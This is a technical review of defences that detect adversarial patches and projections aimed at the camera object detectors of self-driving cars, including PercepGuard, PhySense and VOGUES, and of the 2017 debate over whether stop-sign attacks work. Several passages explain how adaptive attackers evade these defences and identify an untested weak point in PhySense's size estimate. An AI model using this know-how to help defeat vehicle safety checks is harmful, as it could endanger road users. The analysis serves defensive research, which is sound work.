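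When the attacker controls all three sensors, detection is lower than the 85.67% that PercepGuard achieved from boxes alone. Man and colleagues attribute this to the network's larger capacity, which makes it more susceptible to adversarial inputs. A simpler reason may be that six of the ten inputs are now numbers the attacker can set without having to find a patch that produces them. An extra sensor helps only while the attacker doesn't control it, and a network trained to rely on it is more vulnerable once the attacker does.

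The size of both effects is uncertain, because the 85.67% comes from real videos with five classes and the other figures from simulated ones with three. The false positive rate on Carla was also higher, at 8%, so that version raised alarms more readily in the first place. A fair comparison would run the same attack on Carla with the boxes alone. The velocities do seem to help against the powerful projector, though. On Carla, with honest speed readings, PercepGuard detected 96.91% of those attacks. (The paper gives the success rate as 1.9%, where the formula gives 2.8%.)

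Man and colleagues also suggest, but don't test, hiding some of the context from the attacker, for instance by randomly changing the camera's direction or focal length. An attacker who can't predict how the boxes should move would find it harder to imitate that movement.

### Road tests with a monitor and a projector

For the road tests, the team drove one vehicle behind another and recorded 45 videos with a dashcam in the following car. They either mounted a 40-inch monitor on the back of a pickup truck or taped a small projector to the following car's dashboard and aimed it at the truck. The dashcam stamped the following car's GPS speed on each frame. The team copied the speeds out by hand and analysed the recordings afterwards, so PercepGuard never controlled a car. They drove in a parking garage by day and night, but on a campus street only at night, because sunlight would have overwhelmed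 both devices. They counted an attack as effective if the detector gave the false label in three consecutive frames.

The simplest attacks displayed ordinary photographs. On the monitor, YOLOv3 recognised people in 63.2% of attempts and stop signs in only 40%, perhaps because the stop signs had no pole. Both rates were lower with the projector. The team also computed patches to make YOLOv3 detect the truck as a person. They doubled the red and green channels and halved the blue to compensate for the colours of the camera and displays. On the monitor, the unaware version worked in 52.2% of attempts and the adaptive version in 45.5%.

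PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 effective attacks, or 96%, including all the optimised patches. Both misses involved photographs of people on the monitor while the vehicles drove at 2 mph, a plausible speed for a pedestrian. Man and colleagues argue that a human driver could deal with such cases in time. Making a car brake for a nonexistent person at that speed also does little harm.

The 96% road result is weaker evidence than it sounds. The 45 attacks cover eight combinations of content and device, an average of fewer than six each, and a defence that caught only 61% of attacks would still have a 5% chance of catching six in a row. The optimised patches were also equivalent to the 20-pixel size, against which PercepGuard had already detected 98.74% of adaptive attacks in simulation. The road tests did not include the 60-pixel patch that succeeded one time in eight.

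Man and colleagues estimate that such a patch would need a 120-inch outdoor screen at a distance of five metres, costing perhaps $40,000, and that a projector bright enough for daylight would cost $375,000 used. A 120-inch widescreen picture is about 2.7 metres wide and 1.5 metres high, roughly the width of a lorry. A printed sheet of that size is cheap and works in sunlight, but it would limit the attacker to one fixed pattern, and the tests do not show how much that would reduce the attack's success rate.

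The physical attacks also made the boxes jump about more than the simulated attacks did, and the adaptive patches, which were supposed to control the boxes, made them even less stable. This instability helped PercepGuard, and an attack that holds its boxes steady would remove that advantage. *FlyTrap* (2025) reports such an attack, which cut PercepGuard's alarm rate to 2.8%.

### False alarms in ordinary traffic

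A false positive rate of 5% per object adds up quickly in traffic. With ten objects in view and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-0.95^{10}\approx 0.40$$

At the 8% that Man and colleagues measured on Carla, it would be 57%. Errors are unlikely to be fully independent, since a bump in the road shifts every box at once. False alarms would then come in bunches. But PercepGuard repeats its comparison whenever a new box arrives, so an object that stays in view for ten seconds has many chances to set off an alarm.

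The false alarm rate can also rise when the roads differ from those in the training data. When Man and colleagues trained the network on Carla and tested it on BDD100K, it raised false alarms on 17% of benign objects. They also used Carla to train the network for the road tests, though with speed as an extra input, and did not report its false alarm rate. They warn against training on American videos and using the network in the United Kingdom, where pedestrians would more often be on the other side of the picture, but expect that some further training on local data would be enough.

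Other teams have found more errors than PercepGuard's original evaluation did. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023), which proposes a rival defence, tested PercepGuard on 147 sequences from BDD100K in which YOLOv3 mistook cars for pedestrians. PercepGuard's F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate, was 0.781, against 0.812 to 0.834 for the rival. With equal numbers of attacked and benign objects, the original true positive rate of 99.6% and false positive rate of 5% would give an F1 of about 0.97. The developers of PhySense later measured a false positive rate of 23% for PercepGuard.

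With error rates like these, a car can't brake at every alarm. It also can't safely discard the suspicious object, because an object labeled as a person might really be one. Man and colleagues recommend that PercepGuard send the planner a warning without discarding the object.

### False movement with a true label

PercepGuard checks whether an object's label fits its movement, so it has little to detect when an attacker leaves the label alone and fakes a believable movement. In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving*, Lou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) placed two A3-sized pieces of cardboard beside a parked car. Reflections from the cardboard shifted the car's bounding box in the lidar data, typically by less than a metre. A test car driving past then badly mispredicted the parked car's path in 18 of 20 trials, and in some of them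 it planned an emergency stop. The team also ran PercepGuard on 400 attacked scenes from a driving dataset, and it flagged four (1%), which is below its false positive rate on benign objects in BDD100K.

A test of whether the movement is physically possible did better. The attack often made the car's heading swing wildly from frame to frame, so Lou and colleagues calculated the largest change a real car could make,

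$$\Delta h_{\max}=\frac{v\,\Delta t\,\tan\theta_{\max}}{L_w}$$

where $v$ is its speed, $\Delta t$ the time between frames, $\theta_{\max}$ the maximum steering angle and $L_w$ the distance between its axles. They flagged any scene in which the heading exceeded this limit at least twice, and caught 178 of the 400 attacks. The other 222 stayed within the limit or broke it only once.

A smoother false movement would also pass this test. In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026) computed a fixed camouflage for the body of a car. As another vehicle approaches, its viewing angle changes, and so does its detector's error. Over three frames, the camouflaged car's 3D box drifted by about half a metre on average, a little further each time, as if the car were cutting in. One term in the objective keeps the box's size, heading and confidence close to their true values.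 In simulation, the false cut-in caused hard braking in 55% to 62% of scenes not used in the optimisation, depending on the driving software. When the team optimised the camouflage for the test scenes, the figure reached 87.5% for one group of eight scenes. The attacker needs to know the detector, because a camouflage computed for one detector barely moved the boxes of another.

Ju and colleagues mention consistency checks such as PercepGuard as a possible defence but do not test one. PercepGuard would probably accept the false track, because the label "car" is correct and real cars sometimes cut in.

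Several of PercepGuard's developers made the same criticism a year later. In *VOGUES*, Muller, Man and colleagues (2024) note that PercepGuard does not check whether an attacker has falsified the movement. Their new defence uses a separate network to locate the parts of each object, such as the wheels and roof of a car or the head and limbs of a person. If an attack moves a pedestrian's box to the side of the road, the head and limbs stay where the pedestrian is, and VOGUES raises an alarm because the box and the parts no longer match.

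### No box, no comparison

Hiding attacks defeat PercepGuard more simply, because its algorithm runs once for each new box. If a patch hides a pedestrian from the start, there is no box to check, so PercepGuard raises no alarm. If the pedestrian disappears halfway, the track ends just as it does when someone walks behind a parked van, and again PercepGuard raises no alarm.

Creating attacks are different because an invented object has a box whose movement PercepGuard can check. Each time YOLOv3 recognised one of the stop signs on the monitor, PercepGuard detected that it was travelling along the road with the truck.

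Man and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect hidden objects, and suggest cross-checking the camera against lidar, assuming the attacker has not compromised both sensors. VOGUES offers a way to detect hidden objects with the camera alone. A patch that suppresses the box around a pedestrian may leave the head and limbs detectable by a second network, and detecting parts without an object is grounds for an alarm. An adaptive attacker would have to suppress the parts too. For attacks on trackers, Muller and colleagues found that evading VOGUES as well required a perturbation 49.9% stronger than fooling the tracker alone.

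## Combining size, texture, behaviour and interactions: PhySense

To pass PercepGuard's check, an attacker has to falsify only the boxes around an object. PhySense infers its own label from the object's size, surface texture, behaviour and interactions with other road users. If the detector's label differs, PhySense raises an alarm and offers its own label as a correction. Yu and colleagues tested it on bicycles, buses, cars, pedestrians and trucks, but not on traffic signs. Like PercepGuard, PhySense misses hidden objects.

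### From a flat box to a solid one

A toy car close to the camera can fill as many pixels as a real car far away, so a flat box reveals little about size. PhySense therefore begins with another neural network, adapted from a published system for tracking objects in 3D with a single camera. For each object, this network estimates the eight corners of a 3D box in coordinates fixed to the road. The average of the corners is the object's position $c$, and changes in position between frames give its speed and acceleration. At $f_r$ frames a second, the acceleration along one axis is

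$$a(t)=f_r^2\,\big[c(t)-2\,c(t-1/f_r)+c(t-2/f_r)\big]$$

Yu and colleagues calculate acceleration only along the ground, because vertical movement is small and noise can easily exceed it. The formula magnifies noise in the horizontal directions too. In the team's simulated recordings, which run at five frames a second, an error of 10 centimetres in the latest position changes the calculated acceleration by 2.5 m/s², as much as fairly firm braking.

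The 3D box also has a length, a width and a height. PhySense divides each dimension into bins and counts how many objects of each class in a labelled dataset fall into each bin. If a new object's width falls into bin $b$, the probability that it belongs to class $y$ is

$$P(y\mid b)=\frac{P(b\mid y)\,P(y)}{\sum_{y'}P(b\mid y')\,P(y')}$$

which is simply the share of objects in that bin that belong to $y$. If the dataset contains 1,000 objects between 1.6 and 2 metres wide, and 930 of them are cars, a new object of that width has a 93% probability of being a car.

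### Texture, behaviour and interactions

To check texture, PhySense picks eight small regions at random inside the object's box and describes them with local binary patterns, which record which of a pixel's eight neighbours are brighter than it. Each pixel therefore has one of $2^8=256$ patterns, and PhySense counts how often each occurs. Metal and cloth produce different counts, and a set of decision trees converts the counts into a probability for each class. A patch that covers 15% of the box will on average cover only about one of the eight regions.

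For behaviour, PhySense feeds an object's recent positions, speeds, accelerations and sizes to a recurrent network, which estimates how likely the object is to be, for example, a vehicle turning left. Few datasets label such behaviours. Yu and colleagues started from one with 14 kinds, covering only vehicles and pedestrians, and three people labelled further recordings by watching animations of the 3D boxes, which produced 13,857 examples. After the network makes its estimates, PhySense uses fixed rules to remove any behaviour that the measured movement contradicts, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one.

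Interactions help because a mislabelled object still affects the traffic around it. A driver following a car keeps a safe distance however a detector labels the car. PhySense extends the current paths of two objects to the point where they would cross and estimates when each would get there. If both would arrive soon and at nearly the same time, it treats them as interacting. It also treats objects as interacting if they are so close that the areas in which each might collide overlap. Further rules sort the interactions into 25 types, such as a vehicle yielding to a cyclist.

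### One labelling for the whole scene

PhySense combines the evidence in a conditional random field, a model that scores every possible combination of labels for a group of related objects and picks the best. Each object is a node in a graph, and an edge joins each interacting pair. For labels $y_1,\dots,y_K$ the score is

$$E=\sum_{k}\Big[\sum_{f}p(y_k\mid f)+w_1(y_k)\!\!\sum_{b\in B(y_k)}\!\!p_b(k)\Big]+\sum_{(k,j)}w_2(y_k,y_j)$$

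The sum over $f$ adds the probabilities from size and texture. $B(y)$ is the set of behaviours that belong to class $y$, and $p_b(k)$ is the probability that object $k$ shows behaviour $b$. The last sum runs over interacting pairs. Yu and colleagues call $E$ an energy. Such models usually minimise energy, but here a higher score is better. Training adjusts the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ so that no wrong labelling scores higher than the true one.

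Suppose a patch on car A makes the detector call it a pedestrian, and car B is following it. A lorry partly hides car A, so its size is uncertain. The numbers below are invented, with two classes, one size probability per object and $w_1=1$:

| | Size | Texture | Behaviour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is a car | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| A is a pedestrian | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| B is a car | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
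| B is a pedestrian | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

On its own, A would be labelled a pedestrian, because the patch has distorted its texture. But A and B are interacting. Let $w_2$ be 0.5 for two cars, 0.2 for a car and a pedestrian, and 0.1 for two pedestrians. Labelling both as cars then scores $1.4+2.4+0.5=4.3$, while labelling A a pedestrian and B a car scores $1.6+2.4+0.2=4.2$. The two labellings in which B is a pedestrian score 2.2 and 2.3. PhySense therefore labels both objects as cars, which contradicts the detector's "pedestrian" label and raises the alarm.

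Because the score adds probabilities instead of multiplying them, no single cue can rule out a label. An object five metres long is almost certainly not a pedestrian, but its length can lower that label's score by at most one point, which other cues can make up. This protects PhySense when one cue is badly wrong, but it also lets an attacker succeed without falsifying every cue.

To save time, PhySense runs its full calculation only on new or disputed objects. It matches each 3D box to boxes in earlier frames by distance and overlap. If PhySense and the detector agreed earlier that an object was a car, and the detector still returns "car", the object keeps that label. Carrying labels over helps when something briefly blocks the view, but it creates the same risk as ADAV's stored outputs, because once a patch has fooled both the detector and PhySense, later frames keep the wrong label.

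### Results on recordings and on the road

Yu and colleagues computed attacks with three published methods, two for patches and one for a projector. They added the patterns digitally to road users in nuScenes and KITTI, two collections of real driving recordings, and in videos from the Carla simulator. They rotated each pattern with its object and removed it when the patched side faced away from the camera. The detector was YOLOv3, and the team counted only objects that it labelled correctly without the pattern and wrongly with it. The results for large patches were:

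| Dataset | Sequences | Attacks detected | Labels corrected | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 21,763 | 99.65% | 98.34% | 5.14% |
| KITTI | 5,212 | 100% | 99.99% | 0% |
| Carla | 26,854 | 99.88% | 98.86% | 5.05% |

Small patches gave almost the same results. Most of the mistakes were between cars and trucks, which matters little for safety. A false positive would matter more if PhySense relabelled a real pedestrian as a car and the vehicle acted on the new label.

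The nuScenes figures are not entirely consistent. Yu and colleagues also report a false negative rate of 5.43%, defined as objects that both the detector and PhySense mislabel. But if PhySense corrects 98.34% of mislabelled objects, no more than 1.66% of them can still be wrong. Some of the behaviour examples also came from nuScenes and KITTI, so PhySense may do less well on unfamiliar roads.

Liu, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Aware Spatiotemporal Consistency for Transferable Defense of Autonomous Driving Perception*, got weaker results when they tested PhySense on nuScenes with a newer detector, YOLOv8. PhySense detected 91.5% of attacks with large patches, corrected 86.5% of labels and had a false positive rate of 8.8%. They were promoting a rival defence, and their patches differed from the originals, but the gap suggests that PhySense may not reach 99% with every detector.

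PhySense's components took about 70 milliseconds when run one after another, with over half of that time spent on texture. Yu and colleagues cut the average to 37 milliseconds, or about 27 frames a second, by running some of them in parallel. The delay shifted a car's path in a simulator by less than three centimetres on average along each axis.

For the road tests, the team drove a Tesla Model 3 for 8.6 hours in places such as car parks, residential streets and main roads. They put printed patches, screens or projected patterns on a small two-door car and an SUV. Daylight often made the screens and projector ineffective, so the team tested those in the evening or indoors. PhySense corrected slightly fewer labels than on the datasets because passing traffic sometimes blocked the view. The team used the Tesla only to record video, which they copied to a computer and analysed there, so the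 results don't apply to Tesla's own software.

### Testing PercepGuard again, and removing one cue at a time

Yu and colleagues also ran PercepGuard on their attacks. It detected 95.9% of them, close to its original results, but had a false positive rate of 23.3%. When they used PercepGuard's movement-based labels as corrections, the labels were right for 72.7% of attacked objects. They were right for every vehicle, but PercepGuard often classified pedestrians and cyclists as vehicles too.

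The team suggests that patches failed in some frames, leaving gaps in the track that made a cyclist seem to jump forward at the speed of a car. It also suggests that PercepGuard learned during training to associate the distorted boxes of patched vehicles with the label "vehicle", which biased it towards that label. If so, including attacked objects in the retest's training data may have caused some of the false alarms. However, Liu and colleagues measured a similar false positive rate of 23.6%.

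To find out how much each cue contributes, Yu and colleagues removed one at a time and retrained PhySense:

| Cue removed | Labels corrected |
|---|---|
| None | 98.3% |
| Interactions | 88.6% |
| Texture | 87.0% |
| Behaviour | 83.3% |
| Size | 70.2% |

Size is by far the most useful cue, which makes sense for this set of classes, since a person and a car differ greatly in size and a single frame can show the difference. Texture is useful even with little data. PhySense still corrected 95.2% of labels when it sampled one region instead of eight.

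### Three attackers who know about PhySense

Local binary patterns, decision trees and fixed rules change their output in jumps, so they provide no useful gradients for an attacker to follow. Yu and colleagues therefore computed adaptive attacks with a genetic algorithm. It starts with many candidate patterns, keeps the ones that score best, and combines and alters them to make the next generation. The team tried three targets:

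| What the attacker tries to change | Examples with at least one bypass |
|---|---|
| The texture and behaviour cues | 12.0% |
| The final probabilities of the detector and PhySense | 7.0% |
| The labels carried over from earlier frames | 0% |

A bypass occurs when the detector and PhySense return the same false label. Most of the patterns could not sustain this agreement over time, but a single success in a sequence counted as a bypass. Even the 12.0% figure may therefore overstate how often a car would have acted on a false label. The patterns rarely worked in physical tests.

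These results show much less about how PhySense would fare against a stronger attacker. The attack on the final probabilities takes all four cues into account, so with enough time it should do at least as well as the attack on texture and behaviour, but it did worse. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the computing time, since each candidate pattern had to be tried on every training sample. The search evidently stopped well short of the best pattern, so the attack's low success rate partly reflects a weak search rather than a strong defence. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with considerable time and computing power could still succeed.

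Missing gradients are also a smaller obstacle than they seem. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes a way round them: the attacker runs the real component to get its output, but uses a smooth approximation of it to calculate gradients. Yin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *ADC*, found another way to attack SCEME, the defence that checks whether objects fit their surroundings. They could not trace gradients from SCEME's result back to the image, so they split the problem into three steps:

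1. They changed the image until the detector returned the false label.
2. They calculated how SCEME's internal description of each object would have to change to pass as normal.
3. They changed the image again to produce those descriptions while keeping the false label.

Among attacks that changed the label, the share that escaped detection rose from 19.9% to 90.5%, while the share of objects mislabelled fell only from 97.0% to 88.6%. In one picture, the attack caused a car to be labelled as a television and part of the car park as a table, so that the television label seemed less out of place.

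Those attacks added faint digital noise to the whole picture. When Yin and colleagues confined the noise to the target object, the share mislabelled dropped to 66.7%, though 88.7% of the false labels still escaped detection. The attack was also less successful in pictures with more objects. An attacker with a single patch would probably have similar trouble with PhySense's interaction cue, because a sticker on one car can't easily change how the car behind it moves.

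Yu and colleagues have released PhySense's code, behaviour labels and trained models, which could help someone develop a stronger attack. *FlyTrap* already lists PhySense among the defences its attack is designed to bypass.

### The untested target: estimated size

None of the three adaptive attacks targeted the size estimate, although removing size reduced PhySense's performance most. Yu and colleagues chose texture and behaviour because both carry large weights and depend on machine learning. But size also depends on machine learning, since a network produces the 3D boxes. That network takes the same input image as the detector and, unlike the decision trees, has gradients.

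Other teams have shown that physical patterns can distort distances estimated from one camera. In *π-Jack*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues increased the average error by over 14 metres. *Physical Adversarial Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation via Shape-Varying Patches* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a patch about one-ninth the size of the target car that caused an average error of 18 metres over more than 98% of the car.

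A wrong distance can produce a wrong size, because an object's real width is proportional to its width in pixels multiplied by its distance. Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide is 20 metres away and the system places it at 6 metres. The system then calculates a width of 0.54 metres, about the width of a person. But the car's height also shrinks, from 1.5 to 0.45 metres, so a wrong distance alone doesn't make a car the size of a pedestrian. The attacker would also have to change the box's proportions, as the adaptive patches against PercepGuard did, or target the network's size output directly. A small change could be enough when the scores are close. In the example with cars A and B, lowering the size probability for "A is a car" from 0.7 to 0.6 makes "pedestrian" score higher, by 4.3 to 4.2.

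Nobody has reported such an attack on PhySense, and a network that estimates the distance of every pixel differs from one that returns 3D boxes. The difference may be small, however. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) notes that the π-Jack patch also worked against 3D object detection.

A false 3D box would damage more than the size cue, because PhySense also uses these boxes to get the positions and speeds for behaviour and interactions. Three of its four cues therefore depend on one network. The texture cue does not, but it comes from the surface that the patch covers.

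### Two tasks on one image

A simpler check uses outputs that many driving systems already produce. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, compare an object detector with an instance segmentation model, which outlines each object pixel by pixel. A box and an outline match if they have the same label and sufficient overlap, for example 50%. If the detector finds $N_{det}$ objects, the segmentation model finds $N_{seg}$ and $m$ of them match, the consistency score is the harmonic mean of $m/N_{det}$ and $m/N_{seg}$, which simplifies to

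$$C=\frac{2m}{N_{det}+N_{seg}}$$

A score below a threshold raises an alarm. With 10 boxes, 8 outlines and 7 matches, $C$ is $14/18$, or about 0.78.

The team tested 30 pairs of models on 1,000 dashcam images with digital noise over the whole picture. When the noise targeted one model, the AUC was above 85% for every pair and reached 99.9% for the best. The best pairs had similar architectures. This is surprising, because noise computed for one model more easily fools another with a similar architecture. But the two models detected different numbers and kinds of nonexistent objects, so their outputs still disagreed.

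Chen and colleagues then attacked both models at once. Their joint attack maximised the sum of the two models' errors, and an adaptive version also rewarded similar outputs. The table gives mean average precision on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Attack | Detector | Segmentation | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| Detector only | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| Joint | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
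| Joint, rewarding similar outputs | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

Even the adaptive attack left a clear gap between attacked and clean images, with an AUC of 0.95. Chen and colleagues note that a better similarity measure might improve the attack. The attacker's goal matters even more, because all these attacks tried to ruin every detection in the picture, which is about the easiest kind of attack to detect with this score. If the segmentation model finds ten objects and a patch hides one of them from the detector, $C$ is $18/19$, or about 0.95, which is above the average for clean images. If the patch hides the object from both models, the other nine match perfectly and $C$ is 1.

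The team also printed a stop sign with an adversarial pattern and drove a test vehicle towards it from 50 metres away. The pattern fooled the detector at 25 and 20 metres, while the segmentation model still found the sign. The check ran on the vehicle's own processor and logged an alarm, but did not pass it to the driving system. The test shows that the check can work on a real road, but the team had optimised the pattern only against the detector.

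### Appearance and movement in one network

Liu and colleagues argue that PhySense keeps its visual and movement cues too separate, combining them only at the end. Their defence feeds two streams into one network. The visual stream reuses features the detector has already computed for each object. The movement stream uses nine numbers from the 3D box: two for position, three for size, two for velocity and two for acceleration.

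The network encodes the nine numbers in two ways, one that responds mainly to large changes and one that also responds to small ones, such as a box jittering between frames. It uses each encoding to select the visual features that best fit the movement. The two selections should be similar for a genuine object. The network feeds any difference between them back into the visual stream and repeats the process over three layers.

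At the end, the visual stream gives class probabilities $P^{vis}$ and the movement stream gives $P^{kin}$. The network measures their disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, taken in both directions:

$$E_t=D_{KL}(P^{kin}\,\Vert\,P^{vis})+D_{KL}(P^{vis}\,\Vert\,P^{kin})$$

If $E_t$ exceeds 0.2, the defence raises an alarm and uses the movement label. With two classes, if appearance gives "car" 90% and movement gives it 80%, $E_t$ is about 0.08 and there is no alarm. If appearance gives "pedestrian" 90% and movement gives "car" 90%, $E_t$ is about 3.5 and the defence raises an alarm.

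On nuScenes with large patches, this defence detected 93.5% of attacks with a false positive rate of 4.1%, and took 19 milliseconds. A version that kept the streams separate until the end detected only 79.0%, so coupling them seems to help. However, when Liu and colleagues moved the defence to a different detector without retraining it, detection on one dataset fell from 93.6% to 84.2%.

The disagreement score is smooth, so an attacker can follow its gradients. Liu and colleagues gave attackers full knowledge of the detector and the defence. The strongest attack minimised $E_t$ while making the detector return a false label, and it reduced detection from 93.5% to 76.1%. About one false label in four therefore went undetected, a far larger share than the genetic search achieved against PhySense, though the defences and measures differ. The reported false positive rate also rose from 4.1% to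 12.5%. An attack shouldn't change the results for benign objects unless the threshold changes too. If the team did lower the threshold, detection at the original setting would have been below 76.1%.

### How independent are cues from the same pixels?

If two checks each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both. If every attack that fools one also fools the other, 10% get past both and the second check adds nothing. For cues from a single camera, the share falls between these figures and depends on the attack. Yu and colleagues measured what happens when each cue is removed, but not how often several cues fail together under attack, which is needed to estimate PhySense's security.

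The available evidence suggests substantial dependence between models that share an input. *BiTAA* (2025) presents a single perturbation that both degrades object detection and distorts estimated distance, and the method can also produce patches. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, noise optimised only against a detector cut the accuracy of a segmentation model with the same type of backbone (the part of a network that extracts visual features) from 19.8 to 1.5. The accuracy of a segmentation model with a different type of backbone fell from 21.0 to 9.4. Using different architectures thus makes shared failures less likely, but the models still share an input.

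The defence by Liu and colleagues similarly depends on the detector. Its visual stream uses the detector's internal features, and its movement stream starts from the detector's boxes. The defence has only the camera's estimate of how an object moves, and a patch can change that estimate without changing the object. Liu and colleagues' argument that an attacker can't easily forge the way an object moves therefore applies only to the object's actual movement.

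PhySense can instead take its 3D boxes from lidar, so that size, position and speed no longer depend on the camera. Yu and colleagues tried this with an older lidar detector from Apollo, an open-source driving system. Accuracy fell to 85.6% because the detector sometimes missed objects, even without an attack on the lidar.

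## Whether a patch can work at every distance: the stop-sign dispute and VisionGuard

As a car drives towards a stop sign, from 50 metres away to 5, the sign becomes ten times wider in the camera's image. If no printed pattern could fool a detector over that whole range, every attack would leave some frames correctly classified, and a check over time could always look for the conflict between those frames and the wrong ones. Researchers disagreed in 2017 about whether such a pattern was possible. The question still matters because VisionGuard, a 2024 defence, relies on patches failing at some point during the approach.

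### The dispute of 2017

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that adversarial signs posed little threat to a moving car. They photographed stop signs from a car and used three standard methods to compute adversarial patterns for 100 of the pictures. They then printed the clean and altered signs on A4 paper, photographed the prints from two distances and ran YOLO on the photographs:

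| Printed sign | Detected at 0.5 m | Detected at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 65% | 28% |
| Pattern from one large step | 57% | 29% |
| Pattern from 20 small steps | 29% | 27% |
| Pattern from a numerical optimiser | 34% | 33% |

The strongest pattern more than halved the detection rate at half a metre, but none of the patterns reduced it noticeably at 1.5 metres. However, YOLO missed 72% of the clean signs at 1.5 metres, so there were few detections left for an attack to prevent. An A4 print at 0.5 and 1.5 metres looks about as large as a full-size American stop sign at 2 and 5.5 metres, respectively, and a car has to start braking well before it gets that close.

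Distance did not always weaken the attack. The team also computed patterns against a separate sign classifier, and these were coarser. With one set, YOLO detected 47% of the prints at half a metre and 7% at 1.5 metres, compared with 67% and 30% for clean prints. Lu and colleagues concluded that a pattern works best at one particular distance.

They also attached larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen, running YOLO on two frames a second. YOLO labelled one altered sign a sports ball in two frames, but otherwise did about as well on the altered prints as on the clean ones. The team argued that a rolling majority vote would therefore protect a car, especially since the vote would start with many correctly labelled frames from far away.

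Lu and colleagues had computed each pattern for a single picture, and they asked whether anyone could make one that worked from most viewpoints. About a week later, OpenAI's *Robust adversarial inputs* (2017) reported that enlarging an ordinary adversarial picture of a cat by 0.2% restored the correct label, but that pictures optimised for many scales and perspectives kept their false labels. Athalye and colleagues then tested EOT on 1,000 pictures, applying 1,000 random transformations to each. On average, the classifier returned the attacker's label 96.4% of the time. For 200 simulated 3D objects the average was 83.4%, though the rate was much lower for some objects.

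Eykholt and colleagues brought the argument back to road signs. Besides the drive-by test with the "Speed Limit 45" label, they ran another against a second classifier, trained mostly on German signs. Their stickers fooled it in 87.5% of sampled frames.

Lu's team disputed this in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017), where they ran YOLO and another detector, Faster R-CNN, on the pictures and videos of these signs. Both detectors found every altered sign in the pictures, and in the videos they found altered signs about as well as real ones. The team's explanation was that Eykholt and colleagues had removed most of the effect of distance by cropping each sign closely and resizing it to 32 by 32 pixels. A detector has to locate the sign, and its boxes are rarely accurate, so the pattern would also have to work at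 many positions within the box.

This was a good objection to treating a classifier as a stand-in for a detector, but weaker evidence that detectors resist attack, because nobody had optimised those signs against YOLO or Faster R-CNN. Lu and colleagues acknowledged this, saying only that there was no evidence yet of a physical pattern that fooled a detector.

### Attacks on detectors

Evidence followed within months, some of it from the sceptics. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) presented patterns that fooled both YOLO and Faster R-CNN. When added digitally, the patterns worked across whole video sequences, though they had to be large. The team also made physical versions. The same month, *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) described a video in which YOLO detected a stickered stop sign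 only when the camera was close to it. The researchers pointed out that a car that detects a sign from a few feet away probably can't stop in time.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, explained what they had changed. YOLOv2 divides a picture into 19 by 19 cells and predicts five boxes for each, so a hiding attack has to suppress 1,805 candidates. The team minimised the highest stop-sign probability among them:

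$$J_d(x)=\max_{s,b}\;P(s,b,\text{stop sign})$$

where $s$ is the cell and $b$ the box. During optimisation they placed and rotated the sign at random, because their first patterns failed as soon as the sign moved to another part of the picture. They also penalised differences between neighbouring pixels, since speckled patterns lost their effect more quickly with distance.

They then filmed a sign, starting from 30 feet away and continuing until it left the picture. The table shows the share of frames in which each detector missed the sign. The team had optimised the patterns only against YOLOv2.

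| Detector and place | Poster over the whole sign | Two stickers |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, indoors | 85.6% | 85.0% |
| YOLOv2, outdoors | 72.5% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, indoors | 85.9% | 58.9% |
| Faster R-CNN, outdoors | 40.2% | 18.9% |

YOLOv2 often detected the stickered sign once the stickers began to leave the picture. The attack also failed at long distances, in poor light and at sharp angles, which blurred the pattern but left the sign's shape, colour and lettering visible. Eykholt and colleagues suggested that an attacker might have to change the sign's outline to succeed in those conditions.

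The test started at 30 feet, which limits what it can show about driving. A car travelling at 30 mph needs about 13 metres to stop, even with hard braking at 7 m/s², and 30 feet is only 9 metres. A patch that works only within that range comes too late if the car has already detected the sign and begun to brake. By 2018, tests had shown that a physical pattern could fool a detector in most frames of a short video, but Lu's original question about a car's whole approach remained open.

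### Mapping where a patch works

Answering it with real cars would mean repeating the same drive over many routes. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, measured this in digital copies of real places instead. They reconstruct a scene from photographs with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents it as a large number of small, coloured, partly transparent blobs. They attach a fixed patch to an object in the reconstruction and produce images from new positions. If $\theta$ describes a viewing position and camera setting, and $\mathcal S(\theta)$ is 1 when the attack succeeds there, the patch's operational envelope is

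$$\mathcal E=\{\theta\in\Theta:\mathcal S(\theta)=1\}$$

The envelope is the set of views from which the patch works. A patch hides a sign throughout a car's approach only if the car's whole path lies inside the envelope.

Yuan and Zhang compared the method with photographs of real patches in seven scenes. Its overall success rates showed 99.3% agreement with the photographs, while the usual method of pasting a transformed patch onto a flat picture showed 93.5%. Pasting also predicted high success at close range and steep angles, where the real patch almost never worked.

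They then tested existing attacks in 59 scenes built around single objects and 28 driving scenes, with more than 2,400 images per scene. A patch that worked from the view used to create it often failed outside a narrow range around that view. In driving scenes, the range depended on direction and on the model under attack. This supports Lu and colleagues' suspicion that success from one position is weak evidence of success throughout a car's approach. Using EOT with realistic 3D geometry widened the range, while the penalties for unprintable colours and abrupt pixel changes had little effect.

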